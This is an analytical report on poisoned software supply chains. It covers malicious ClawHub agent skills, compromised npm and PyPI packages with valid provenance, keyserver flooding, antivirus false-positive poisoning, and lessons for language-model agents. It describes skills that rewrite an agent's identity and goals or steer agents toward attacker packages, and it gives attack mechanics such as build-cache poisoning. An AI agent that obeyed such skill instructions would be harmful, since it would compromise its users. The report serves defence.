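Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 76 to 1,184, mostly because they count different things.

| Count | Malicious skills | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit | 341 | 2,857 skills, of which 12% were malicious |
| A later, larger scan | 824 | More than 10,700 skills, of which about 8% were malicious |
| Antiy's analysis | 1,184 | Skills traced to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 |
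| *MalSkillBench* | 703 | Skills collected from public repositories to build a test for scanners |
| *Technical Report* | 76 | Skills that researchers confirmed by hand, with copies counted separately |

The lowest figure is a minimum because *Technical Report* (2026) scanned an old copy of the marketplace and, for lack of time, did not check everything the scanner flagged. It is unclear who produced the figure of 824, which *ASTELD* (2026) credits to Bitdefender and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) to Koi.

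The counts in the table don't show how often the scanners are wrong. Estimating that would require checking a random sample of skills by hand, including some that the scanners had passed. *ClawHub Security Signals* examines cases in which three scanning methods disagree about a skill. Such a disagreement shows that at least one method is wrong, but not how often each one is.

The large counts also overstate how many separate attackers there were. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 86.3% of its 703 skills used the same trick, which was to present another program as a prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first. A scanner that recognised only this trick would detect most of these skills but might miss most other attacks, so the benchmark also includes malicious skills that the researchers generated.

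That trick is old, and the malware it delivered was mostly of familiar kinds. But skills also allow attacks that contain no malicious code. A few of the 703 rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that a skill can also steer an agent towards packages of the attacker's choice during ordinary programming. The skill could look harmless to a scanner because the malicious code is in a package registry that the scanner doesn't cover. The skill and the package would have to be removed separately.

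Attackers have also targeted plugins. In the spring 2026 Shai-Hulud wave, they put malicious code into extensions that the security company Checkmarx publishes for VS Code, a popular code editor. Evidence about documentation collections, such as Context Hub, still comes mainly from experiments like Shmueli's, though Pandex found one case of real malware.

### Downloads, installations and harm

Estimates of the damage from a poisoned package often start from its usual download count. Trend Micro mentions LiteLLM's 3.4 million downloads in one day, but the malicious versions accounted for only about 119,000. Unit 42 gives the four SAP packages' combined downloads as 570,000 a week, or about 3,400 an hour. If the malicious versions were up for a few hours, their downloads were far below the weekly figure.

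Download counts can overstate the number of victims. They include downloads by mirrors and by scanners, such as the one that installed Claude's malicious package, and one automated build system can download the same package hundreds of times a day. The counts can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and install it from its own copy on many machines.

Installation isn't proof of harm either. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the March attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, although its headline states the exposure as fact. The article also mentions hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines, which is more than the number of downloads, so some of these pipelines must not have separately downloaded the malicious version from PyPI.

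After the October attack, Wiz saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, apparently to run AI models at the victims' expense, so the attack did some harm. Martin reports that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. But organisations have reasons to keep quiet about breaches and may not know about them. The true number is probably between zero and 49,000, a range too wide to be much help in estimating the risk.

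### Delay, removal and scanning

PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores any version released less than, say, three days ago. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were each on PyPI for less than three hours, and those of telnyx, another package hit by the March campaign, for 3 hours 42 minutes. Even a one-day cooldown would have protected anyone installing the packages from PyPI.

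If everyone waited, fewer people could notice a problem in the first hours. A delay would still give researchers who scan new uploads time to find malware, but it might not have exposed the bug that crashed machines in March. Unit 42 also reports malware that stays dormant until certain conditions are met, which could outlast a delay of a few days.

Delays have other gaps. An attacker who registers an invented name can wait until the package is old enough. The attackers who compromised Trivy changed existing version labels, so a rule based on a label's age would not necessarily have caught the change. PyPI advises developers to identify code in their build systems by a fingerprint of its contents instead, because a label can be moved to different code. Urgent security fixes can't wait three days, so two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by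 default.

In March, lock files protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with its dependencies fixed in advance. In October, LiteLLM's release system also published malicious Docker images, which exposed people who automatically took the newest image but not those who stayed on an earlier one.

Fast removal limits the number of new victims but can't recover stolen credentials. The key stolen through Trivy in March led to the LiteLLM attack, so a victim's failure to replace its keys can create victims elsewhere. PyPI has begun to automate the first step of removal by blocking a package when enough trusted reporters flag it. This system blocked telnyx 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, while PyPI needed 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM. Two cases are too few to establish which approach is faster, and LiteLLM's popularity probably brought in reports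 sooner.

Scanning is most promising when there is an earlier version to compare against. In the June 2026 compromise of Red Hat's npm packages, a malicious file was more than 20 times the size of the one it replaced, which even a simple check would flag. A new skill has no earlier version, and its malicious part may be ordinary English, like the instructions in AIR's skill, which no scanner flagged.

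## What signatures and provenance records prove, and how they fared under attack

Scanners judge a package by its contents, but developers can also judge it by its provenance, a record of where it came from and how it was made. For software, this record is usually an attestation, a signed statement of facts such as which system built the package from which source code. Between May and September 2026, attackers published malicious npm packages with genuine attestations at least five times.

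### What a digital signature proves

A signer first creates two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to give out. To sign a file m, a program computes its hash H(m), a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. It then combines the hash with the private key:

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Anyone with the public key can run

Verify(public key, H(m), s)

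which returns "true" only if somebody used the matching private key to sign exactly that file. A valid signature therefore proves that the signer had the private key and that the file has not changed since.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the signing key approved the file. It doesn't prove that the signer was the key's rightful owner, that the file is safe, or that its contents are true. If the BBC reporter had signed his page about hot dogs, the signature would have verified whether or not the page was true. Readers also need the right public key, because an attacker who can substitute their own can make any forgery verify.

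### The Update Framework

If a registry signs everything with one key, anyone who steals that key can forge any of its signatures. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates, divides signing among several keys. Root keys, normally kept offline, determine which other keys are trusted. Targets keys sign the list of available files and their hashes. A snapshot key signs a record of which lists are current, and a timestamp key signs a fresh confirmation of that record at short intervals.

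Under TUF's specification, an installer rejects a list if too few keyholders have signed it, if it has expired, or if its version number is lower than one the installer has already seen. Without the expiry dates and version numbers, an attacker who can't forge a signature could keep offering last year's validly signed list, which includes a software version with a known security hole.

Requiring several signers helps most when their keys are hard to steal together. Suppose that each of three keys has a 10% chance of being stolen. If the thefts are independent and a release needs two signatures, an attacker gets enough keys with probability

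3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If all three keys are on the same laptop, the probability stays near 10%.

TUF mainly protects files on their way from the registry to the reader, and none of the attacks below happened at that stage. A registry that automatically signs whatever it accepts would have signed the malicious packages too. TUF can also require a signature from the developer's own key, which would have been harder for some of these attackers to get.

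### Sigstore and the SLSA levels

Few developers want to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service that npm and PyPI both use, replaces it with a key that lasts for minutes. A typical release takes four steps:

1. GitHub gives the project's release workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically, a short-lived token that identifies the workflow.
2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and shows Sigstore the token. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the workflow's identity.
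3. The workflow signs the attestation and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that anyone can search and nobody can alter unnoticed.

A reader can later check the signature, the identity in the certificate, and whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. There is no old signing key to steal, but an attacker who gets the identity token while the workflow is running can sign as the project.

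The value of an attestation also depends on the system that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard, grades those systems. In its Build track, level 0 requires nothing, and level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform must generate and sign the record, which makes later tampering detectable.

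Level 3 adds protection during the build. The platform has to stop one build from influencing another, even within the same project, and prevent the steps that developers write from accessing the signing secrets. At level 2, anyone who gets code into a build may be able to misuse its signing identity.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers combined three weaknesses to publish malicious versions of its packages, according to SLSA.

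The attackers first proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside account. One of the project's workflows automatically ran the proposed code with the project's privileges. That code put altered files into a cache, where GitHub keeps components to speed up later builds. Unit 42 found that the files sat unused for eight hours, until a maintainer made an ordinary change and the release workflow started.

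The release workflow loaded the altered files from the cache, so the attackers' code ran inside a legitimate release. The code took the identity token from the machine's memory and published to npm directly. The attackers did not need to steal a maintainer's password or change the release workflow.

Between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a public security advisory. The attestations on these versions gave the correct repository, workflow and branch, and were indistinguishable from those on genuine releases.

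The malware was a version of the Shai-Hulud worm, and it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Unit 42 counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of the day, plus some on PyPI, which is consistent with SLSA's total. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) also describes an intrusion into the company's GitHub environment, though not into customers' production systems.

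Outsiders could have seen that something was wrong, because new TanStack packages appeared on npm even though tests had failed in both release runs and the workflow had skipped its publishing step. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened the exposure window by hours. An attacker whose code passed the tests would not have triggered the alert.

### Did level 3 fail?

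Several reports said the malicious TanStack packages had valid SLSA level 3 provenance. Unit 42 called the attack the first documented case of a worm publishing packages with such provenance. If the reports are right, SLSA's highest build level did not stop the attack.

The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and the text of the standard supports this. One TanStack build altered a cache that another build used, and code inside that build reached the signing identity. The signatures were valid, but level 3 forbids both of these things, so a build system that met it would have blocked this route.

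SLSA's isolation requirements predate the attack and explicitly cover this type of cache poisoning. That matters because SLSA's defenders have an obvious interest in saying that the failed system never met the standard, and a standard would be worthless if its defenders could say that after every attack.

The dispute exposes a practical problem, because a valid signature doesn't show which level the builder meets. Readers have to learn that from another source, and even Unit 42, which specialises in such attacks, got it wrong.

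GitHub has since closed part of the route. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026) announced in June that workflows that outsiders can trigger would lose write access to the cache that a project's trusted workflows share. This would have stopped the TanStack attack at its second step, but it doesn't hide the identity token from malicious code that enters a release build some other way.

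Moving to level 3 also changes whom readers have to trust. On GitHub, developers currently reach that level by running the build through a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so whoever controls the shared workflow becomes a target.

### The Red Hat compromise

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of npm packages belonging to Red Hat, a business software company, without having to break into a build. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account compromised through a malicious VS Code extension. It reports that 32 packages were affected and that Red Hat found none of the malicious versions in its products.

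The attackers used the account to create temporary branches, which are separate copies of a project's code. They put a malware-publishing workflow in each branch and gave it the same filename as the project's real release workflow. BoostSecurity Labs recovered nine of these branches, none of which lasted much more than a minute. Its report, *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), explains why none of the usual checks stopped the attack.

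| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review of changes to the main branch | Worked, but didn't matter | The attackers published from other branches |
| npm's permission to publish | Passed | npm checked the organisation, repository and workflow filename, but not the branch or what the workflow did |
| Signature on the provenance | Passed | The build really had run in Red Hat's repository |
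| Readers' usual check of provenance | Passed | It looks for the expected repository and ignores the branch |

The permission in the second row is npm's trusted publishing, the counterpart to PyPI's Trusted Publishers. Outsiders can't see Red Hat's settings, so BoostSecurity Labs inferred them from what the attackers managed to publish. An optional GitHub setting lets projects restrict publishing to chosen branches, but Red Hat apparently had not used it here. The restriction is also optional in PyPI's system.

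The attestations named the temporary branches in plain text. Anyone who accepted only packages built from a release branch would have rejected these packages. Level 3 alone would not have made a difference, because an isolated builder would still have run the attackers' workflow and recorded the same branch.

### Later attacks

Checking the branch would not have caught the next large attack. On 4 August, attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) describes how they added malware to the main branch and created what looked like a normal release. The project's own unchanged workflow then built and published it.

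The attackers released 11 packages this way, all with valid provenance. The malware then used stolen credentials to poison 433 more, which brought the total to 444 packages and 2,212 versions in less than four hours. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives a lower count of over 1,300 versions.

The attackers' changes to keyv lacked the maintainer's signature. Likhith takes this as a sign that the attackers used a stolen token or login session instead of the maintainer's usual setup. SLSA's newer Source Track covers evidence about code changes, such as who made them and whether anyone reviewed them. Readers could refuse packages without such evidence, but a project with only one maintainer may have nobody else to review changes.

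Two smaller cases followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool in late August, all with valid provenance. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

In October, researchers disclosed a way to get valid provenance without breaking into anyone's account. The npm registry identified a trusted repository by its name, and GitHub often lets someone else claim a name after its owner renames or deletes the repository. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages. Bloom demonstrated the attack only on its own package, and it is unknown whether anyone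 else used it. GitHub gives every repository a permanent ID number that would have revealed the change of owner, but npm did not check it. The npm documentation now says that the first successful publication ties the permission to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether this also covers permissions that projects had used before the fix.

The exposed packages average only several hundred downloads a month. But Bloom estimates that coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting their dependencies. At that rate, nobody is likely to check each repository's history by hand.

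Provenance is still useful despite these cases, although valid provenance doesn't prove that a package is safe. When attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of the popular package Axios in March 2026, they had no provenance to attach, and its absence was the clearest warning sign. To avoid that sign, attackers have to get into the repository or the build, where they leave more traces.

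### Should authors sign their own packages?

Some programmers want npm to let authors sign packages themselves, as authors in Linux distributions do. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes one who paid eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author. He could then have reset the password and sent code to about 70,000 companies. Another programmer replied that Linux distributions are safer because few people can publish and updates arrive with a delay, and that a compromised build system would sign malware anyway.

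Whether a required author signature would stop an attack depends on where the author keeps the signing key. The TanStack attackers controlled a build on GitHub's machines, so requiring a signature from a key on a maintainer's own device would probably have stopped them. The Red Hat attackers got in through malware in a code editor and could perhaps have reached a key stored on the same machine, so the requirement might not have stopped them.

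Staged publishing, a newer npm feature, offers some of the same protection without requiring authors to manage a signing key. npm holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. BoostSecurity Labs believes this would have stopped the Red Hat attack. But staged publishing is optional, and it doesn't help if the attacker can also approve releases. In LiteLLM's October compromise, the attacker approved the malicious release with a second stolen token.

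### Signed threat intelligence

Communities that share threat intelligence face a similar problem, because an entry often passes through several organisations before anyone acts on it. MISP, a widely used open-source platform for this, groups information about an incident into an "event". An event can contain indicators, which are technical signs of an attack such as an IP address or a file's hash. Any server that relays an event between organisations could alter it.

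Since 2022, MISP has let the creator of an event mark it as protected and attach the public keys of servers that may pass on changes. A receiving server rejects a later update unless it is signed with one of those keys. This prevents an unlisted server from removing an indicator or adding a harmless company's address.

The protection is weaker when an event first arrives, because the keys come with it and the receiving server has no earlier copy to compare. Servers sign the events, so the signatures don't show which analyst added an indicator or whether it is correct. If a member submits a false indicator in a protected event, it gets the same protection from tampering as a correct one.

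The main standards for exchanging threat data rely less on signatures. STIX is a common format for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions between computers. TAXII 2.1 requires an encrypted connection, which lets the subscriber confirm that it has reached the right server, and it supports password logins. These measures protect an entry in transit, but after the download they can't show whether somebody has altered it.

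STIX 2.1 has a field for an entry's creator but no standard field for a signature. Its rules allow only the creator to issue a new version of an entry, but anyone can type another organisation's identifier into the creator field. A recipient therefore has to rely on the server that delivered the entry, or on a signature the community added by its own method.

There seems to be no public count of how many MISP events are protected or how many STIX feeds are signed. Encrypted connections are surely far more common, since TAXII requires them. Protected events are probably a minority because someone has to turn on protection for each one.

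Many sharing groups also have reasons to avoid strong proof of origin, since a company that reports an attack may not want other members to learn that it was a victim. MISP lets an organisation ask another to publish an event on its behalf. The publisher's signature then shows who vouches for the report, but not who saw the attack. Partly for this reason, communities also judge contributors by their track record, as with MISP's trust scores.

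### The OpenPGP keyserver flooding

A shared source of public keys can itself be poisoned. For many years, people who used OpenPGP, a standard for signing and encrypting email and files, found each other's keys on a network of volunteer-run keyservers. Anyone could upload a key or add a signature to another person's key to vouch that it belonged to that person.

The servers copied entries from one another and never deleted them, because their designers wanted to prevent a government from forcing an operator to remove or replace a key unnoticed. This made the network hard to censor, but it also meant that nobody could remove bad entries from it.

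In June 2019, somebody added huge numbers of junk signatures to the keys of two OpenPGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. Hansen's key received nearly 150,000. Importing such a key could make GnuPG, the most widely used OpenPGP program, so slow that it was practically unusable. The keyservers couldn't remove the signatures and kept copying them to one another.

The attack did its harm through volume alone, without forging a key or persuading anyone of anything false. It also interfered with revocation, the announcement that nobody should trust a key any longer. OpenPGP users learned of revocations by downloading fresh copies of keys from the servers. After the attack, a fresh copy could cripple GnuPG, but users who kept an old copy could miss a revocation. Hansen advised people at high risk to stop using the network immediately.

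GnuPG's developers responded in July by making the program ignore other people's signatures on keys from keyservers by default. A new server, keys.openpgp.org, published an email address only after its owner had confirmed it, and let owners remove their details. Both changes made flooding much harder, but users lost a public way to vouch for each other's keys.

### After an attack

Sigstore's log is permanent too, but flooding it would not have the same effect, because a reader needs only the entry for the package in question. Its permanence helps investigators. npm deleted the malicious Red Hat packages, but BoostSecurity Labs could still look up one of them in the log and find the repository, the exact version of the code, the workflow and a branch that had existed for about a second. With that information, investigators can search for other packages from the same source.

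In its analysis of the August worm, Unit 42 similarly advises investigators to start with the log entry and the workflow's identity rather than whether the signature is valid. The worm contained code to produce valid provenance for itself in one project, although Unit 42 didn't see that code run.

Provenance helps less with withdrawing an item. Revoking a stolen token prevents further releases but leaves existing ones in place. Sigstore's certificates are short-lived, but a signature made before the certificate expires remains valid afterward, so the attestation on a malicious package still verifies even after the registry deletes the package. Somebody has to announce separately that the package is bad, and users have to check for that announcement.

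Under TUF, the registry leaves the bad file out of its next signed list, and version numbers stop an attacker from passing off the old list as current. Neither measure removes copies that people have already installed.

npm's own rules also slowed the TanStack clean-up. The maintainers could withdraw a version only if no other packages depended on it. For the rest, they posted a warning and asked npm's security staff to remove the files. The rule keeps developers from breaking other people's software by deleting a package, but it also means that maintainers can't quickly withdraw the versions on which others rely most.

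The August worm may have carried a trap, like the one in TanStack's malware, for victims who revoke stolen tokens first. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, warned of the trap. Unit 42 found the trap's code in its sample but no instruction to install it. Checking for the trap is still sensible because other copies of the malware may differ.

Notification worked fairly well for TanStack. The public advisory appeared less than five hours after the attack and listed the affected versions in machine-readable form. A company could compare the list with its lock files to find projects that had used a malicious version. But the malicious versions of Red Hat's packages disappeared from npm without a notice. An agent that tried to install one would get a "not found" error, with no warning to check machines where the package was already installed.

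### Signing statements

Software has another advantage over most of what agents read because other people can rebuild it. SLSA describes rebuilders, independent parties that build a package from the same source code on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical result, any difference reveals tampering. A clean rebuild would have exposed the TanStack packages, but not keyv, whose source code contained the malware.

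No comparable test exists for most statements, such as the claim that an IP address attacked a company last Tuesday or that a restaurant is the best in town. A signature can show who made the claim and when, but the reader still has to find other evidence or decide whether to trust the signer.

A signature covers an exact sequence of characters, so it no longer verifies once a search engine cuts a page down to a snippet or an agent summarises the page. The agent can sign its summary, but this proves only who wrote the summary. In Wang and Mannby's chain of agents, signed reports from the corrupted workers would have verified even though they were wrong.

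Provenance records could help more against circular confirmation. If every note in a shared memory linked to the page behind it, an agent that found three notes from the same page could count them as one piece of evidence. The links would have to be complete, because if an agent left out a source, its copy would look like an independent finding. Even accurate records would not show that one person had written several of the original pages, which is why Luo and colleagues' origin labels failed.

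## The antivirus industry's experience with poisoned samples

Antivirus companies ran into circular confirmation years before anyone built agents on language models. Their automatic systems drew on the same pool of suspicious files and treated one another's verdicts as evidence, so a single false verdict could lead many products to flag the same file. Between about 2009 and 2013, one or more unknown parties repeatedly exploited this to make antivirus programs block harmless software.

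### Why companies shared files and verdicts

Antimalware work is automated because new malware appears in huge numbers and each piece circulates only briefly, according to *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), a set of conference slides from Microsoft. No company could find every sample alone. Reuters reported in 2015 that antivirus companies swapped samples, licensed each other's scanning engines and sent files to collection services such as VirusTotal. Anyone could upload a file to VirusTotal and see the results from many antivirus products, and the antivirus companies received the file in return. According to the antivirus company ESET (2011), security firms used the site for the first classification of new samples, among other things.

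Microsoft's system collected files from customers and other companies, analysed them automatically and looked up which other products flagged them. It combined the results with each file's reputation to decide whether the file was malicious. A verdict from a product that Microsoft trusted could help determine that decision before any person had looked at the file. The system then wrote a detection pattern, tested it and sent it to customers. The industry calls these patterns signatures, though they are unrelated to digital signatures. A static pattern is meant to match one particular file, while a proactive pattern also catches variants nobody has seen yet.

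Product tests gave companies another reason to copy. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, explains that magazines liked cheap tests with up to a million files. Testers couldn't check that many by hand, so they partly relied on whether other scanners flagged a file. ESET mentioned one test that counted a file as malware if at least four scanners did. Under that rule, once four companies had wrongly flagged a harmless file, any company that correctly didn't flag it lost points.

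### Experiments with harmless files

A German computer magazine made a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky repeated the experiment with 20 harmless files and presented it to journalists in January 2010. It added false detections for ten of the files and uploaded all 20. Within ten days, other companies flagged all ten files that Kaspersky had falsely detected, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file.

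Kaspersky's account gives no results for the other ten files, which could have shown how many of these alarms were unrelated to copying. Kaspersky concedes that aggressive heuristics, rules of thumb that flag anything unusual, probably caused some of the alarms.

ESET, which had not flagged any of the files, raised further objections on its blog, WeLiveSecurity. It noted that several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten, and that one had merely called them "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. It added that a company might flag a file provisionally because others do, then drop the detection once an analyst looks at it. So the experiment is good evidence that copying happened, but 14 is a poor estimate of how many companies routinely copied. The two companies soon published a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, agreeing that false positives spread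 from one company to another and bias test results.

ESET also suspected a side effect. According to a journalist's article, at least two products had begun to flag a trivial program built with the same compiler settings as Kaspersky's files, possibly because their systems had generalised from the fake detections. Kaspersky Lab (2015) later argued that the experiment could not have caused false positives because the files were clean and useless. If ESET was right, that argument fails, because a pattern learned from a useless file can also match a useful one.

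Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, ran a similar test without adding any false detections of its own. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described the test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later about half of all products did.

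The increase during that week suggests copying. But Sharov was recalling a test from more than three years earlier and didn't name the products. Some of the later products may have independently flagged the same odd modification.

Verdicts could also spread from one antivirus product to another outside experiments. Ullrich (2014), in *The Power of Virustotal to Turn Harmless Binaries Malicious*, retells the story of an investigator who found that ClamAV, a free scanner, had flagged an ordinary desktop-management program. He uploaded the program to VirusTotal for a second opinion, and 14 of about 50 other products flagged it. More of the major companies then added detections, apparently in part because of his upload, and his own organisation's antivirus software began to quarantine the program.

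### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

In November 2012, Kaspersky's products blocked the Steam gaming client and programs from the internet companies Mail.ru and Tencent. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, writes in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) that the company had received several dozen copies of these programs over the preceding months, through VirusTotal and similar channels. Somebody had added malicious code to the copies, so flagging them was correct. The false positives started when the real developers released updates, which resembled the altered copies so closely that Kaspersky's system flagged them too.

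Poisoned samples also affected Microsoft. On 6 March 2013, somebody began sending VirusTotal clean programs that contained fragments of antivirus companies' own detection patterns. The sender used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. About 300 of these files arrived by 12 April, and none had ever been found on a customer's computer. Many antivirus companies flagged them and passed them on. Microsoft's system classified them as disguised malware and generated a proactive detection pattern from the clean part of the program, so the pattern also matched the genuine version.

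Within a day, on 7 March, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility (Jia and Batchelder, 2013, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*). The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. A partner company that had copied one of Microsoft's patterns also had a false positive.

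From 29 April, about 2,000 junk files followed. These were useless files rather than altered programs. Batchelder and Jia assume that the sender was looking for weaknesses in the detection patterns. Microsoft's static patterns relied on a short checksum, which two different files can share. The pattern for one junk file also matched VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program for playing old Nintendo games. Batchelder and Jia class this as "almost" a false positive.

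In August, two of the crafted files turned up in the test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory. Antivirus companies had given them to collection services, which passed them on to testers and other companies. AV-Test selected its samples but ultimately trusted the companies that supplied them. Any product that correctly ignored the two files risked a lower score, so the test put pressure on antivirus companies to repeat the error.

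Batchelder and Jia feared that the sender was rehearsing for an attack on a specific program. They searched the previous three months for signs of such an attack and found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive.

### Who was behind the attacks

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly sending doctored files to VirusTotal to cause false positives in antivirus software from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals. They said the campaign had run on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. They also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish companies that copied his software's detections.

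Kaspersky denied ever conducting such a campaign and pointed out that it had been a victim in 2012. Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident.

Two weeks later, Reuters published extracts from emails it had seen (carried by The Moscow Times as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*). In emails dated 2009, Eugene Kaspersky appears to say that he wants to hit AVG with "falses" and that he had used the method on a Chinese competitor years earlier. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine and came from sources with a hidden agenda. Even if the emails are genuine, they don't confirm that anyone attacked AVG.

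AVG received several waves of bad samples a year for about four years, but its former technology chief did not say who sent them. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted to trick the industry for fun. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013. Some participants suspected another antivirus company, and others thought an attacker was learning how to get malware past the main products. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky, doubted the Reuters story. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because he thought fixing a system built on trust mattered more. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

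### Microsoft's countermeasures

Microsoft changed several parts of its system in 2013, according to Batchelder and Jia.

| Weakness | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrote patterns from the clean parts of altered programs | Detect crafted files automatically, and write only static patterns for them | A mistaken detection affects the altered file but not the genuine program |
| Different files could share the checksum in a static pattern | Require a match on the SHA-1 hash, which is much longer | A junk file can't easily pass for a harmless program |
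| Attackers might submit fake reports in the guise of customers | Watch for anomalies in incoming reports | Unusual bursts of reports stand out |
| Files circulated without anyone knowing their origin | Require companies that share samples to attest where they got them | Files never found on a real computer carry less weight |
| Other products' detections made a file look more important | Stop giving "credit" for those detections | Copied verdicts no longer add up |

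Microsoft also set out to make other companies aware of the problem and helped form a working group across the industry.

The restriction to static patterns is perhaps the most useful idea here, because it limits the harm a wrong verdict can do. But static patterns miss new variants, which is why Microsoft applied the rule only to crafted files. Ending credit for other companies' detections also loses some of the time that sharing saved. The attestations, like any statement of provenance, depended on the suppliers' honesty.

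Other safeguards covered the whole pool. In February 2015, VirusTotal began marking files that came directly from large software companies, so that antivirus companies would know they were clean. VirusTotal (2015) reported that this fixed over 6,000 false positives in a week with Microsoft's files alone. *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (Grooten, 2015) also mentions a separate exchange of data about clean files, which companies could consult before releasing a detection. A year later, VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) reminded companies not to copy detections without scrutiny. It also required every scanning company that received others' results to contribute its own scanner.

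It's hard to tell how much these safeguards helped. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies had grown warier of competitors' verdicts. At AVG, the waves stopped after the company added special filters. But the last wave came in early 2013, before most of the safeguards existed, and the attacker may have lost interest.

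### Copying since then

Companies still copy each other's verdicts. *Details of False Alarms* (2026), by the independent tester AV-Comparatives, covers 20 products tested in March 2026. When AV-Comparatives reports a false alarm, some companies reply that the file must be malware because other products on a multi-scanner site detect it. AV-Comparatives rejects this argument and says it sees such copycat behaviour increasingly often.

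In the same test, 15 of the 20 products flagged a harmless package called Thinkgrinder, but probably no more than eight of those verdicts were independent. Bitdefender, Total Defense and VIPRE had identical false alarms throughout the test. So did Avast, AVG and Norton, and so did F-Secure and TotalAV. Counting each of these groups once leaves ten verdicts. G Data and Fortect also share some detection names with Bitdefender and F-Secure, which probably reduces the count to eight at most. Even these may not be fully independent, because the test doesn't show which company flagged the package first.

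Licensing explains part of the overlap. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware data for researchers, found 11 products that used Bitdefender's engine to some degree. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files daily for over a year and concluded that certain groups of engines should not be treated as independent. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus labels, counts matching labels from related products as one vote. This corrects for known relationships, such as common ownership or a licence, but not for undisclosed copying.

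### What carries over to language-model agents

Microsoft's remedy for copied verdicts should also work for agents that share a memory. Another agent's agreement would count only if that agent had checked the claim against something other than the shared entry. Operators could also apply *ClarAVy*'s rule and give a single vote to ten agents that run on one model and read the same page.

Agents could also copy the idea behind static patterns. An agent that reads an unconfirmed report about a malicious package could refuse only that exact version, rather than everything that looks similar or comes from the same author. This would limit the harm from a false report.

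A label from another antivirus scanner came without reasons, so a company had to trust it or repeat the analysis. Agents have an advantage here because they can pass on the original text along with their conclusion. Doing so eliminated the aggregators' errors in Wang and Mannby's chain.

Other parts of the antivirus companies' experience don't apply so well to shared knowledge sources. Brother can confirm that a printer installer is its own, but no company can supply a list of all true statements. Microsoft also found out about its errors within hours because customers called to complain that their software had stopped working, whereas a person who buys the wrong product on an agent's advice may never notice. Microsoft could then send a correction to every customer, but a wiki's operator can't correct the notes that agents have saved.

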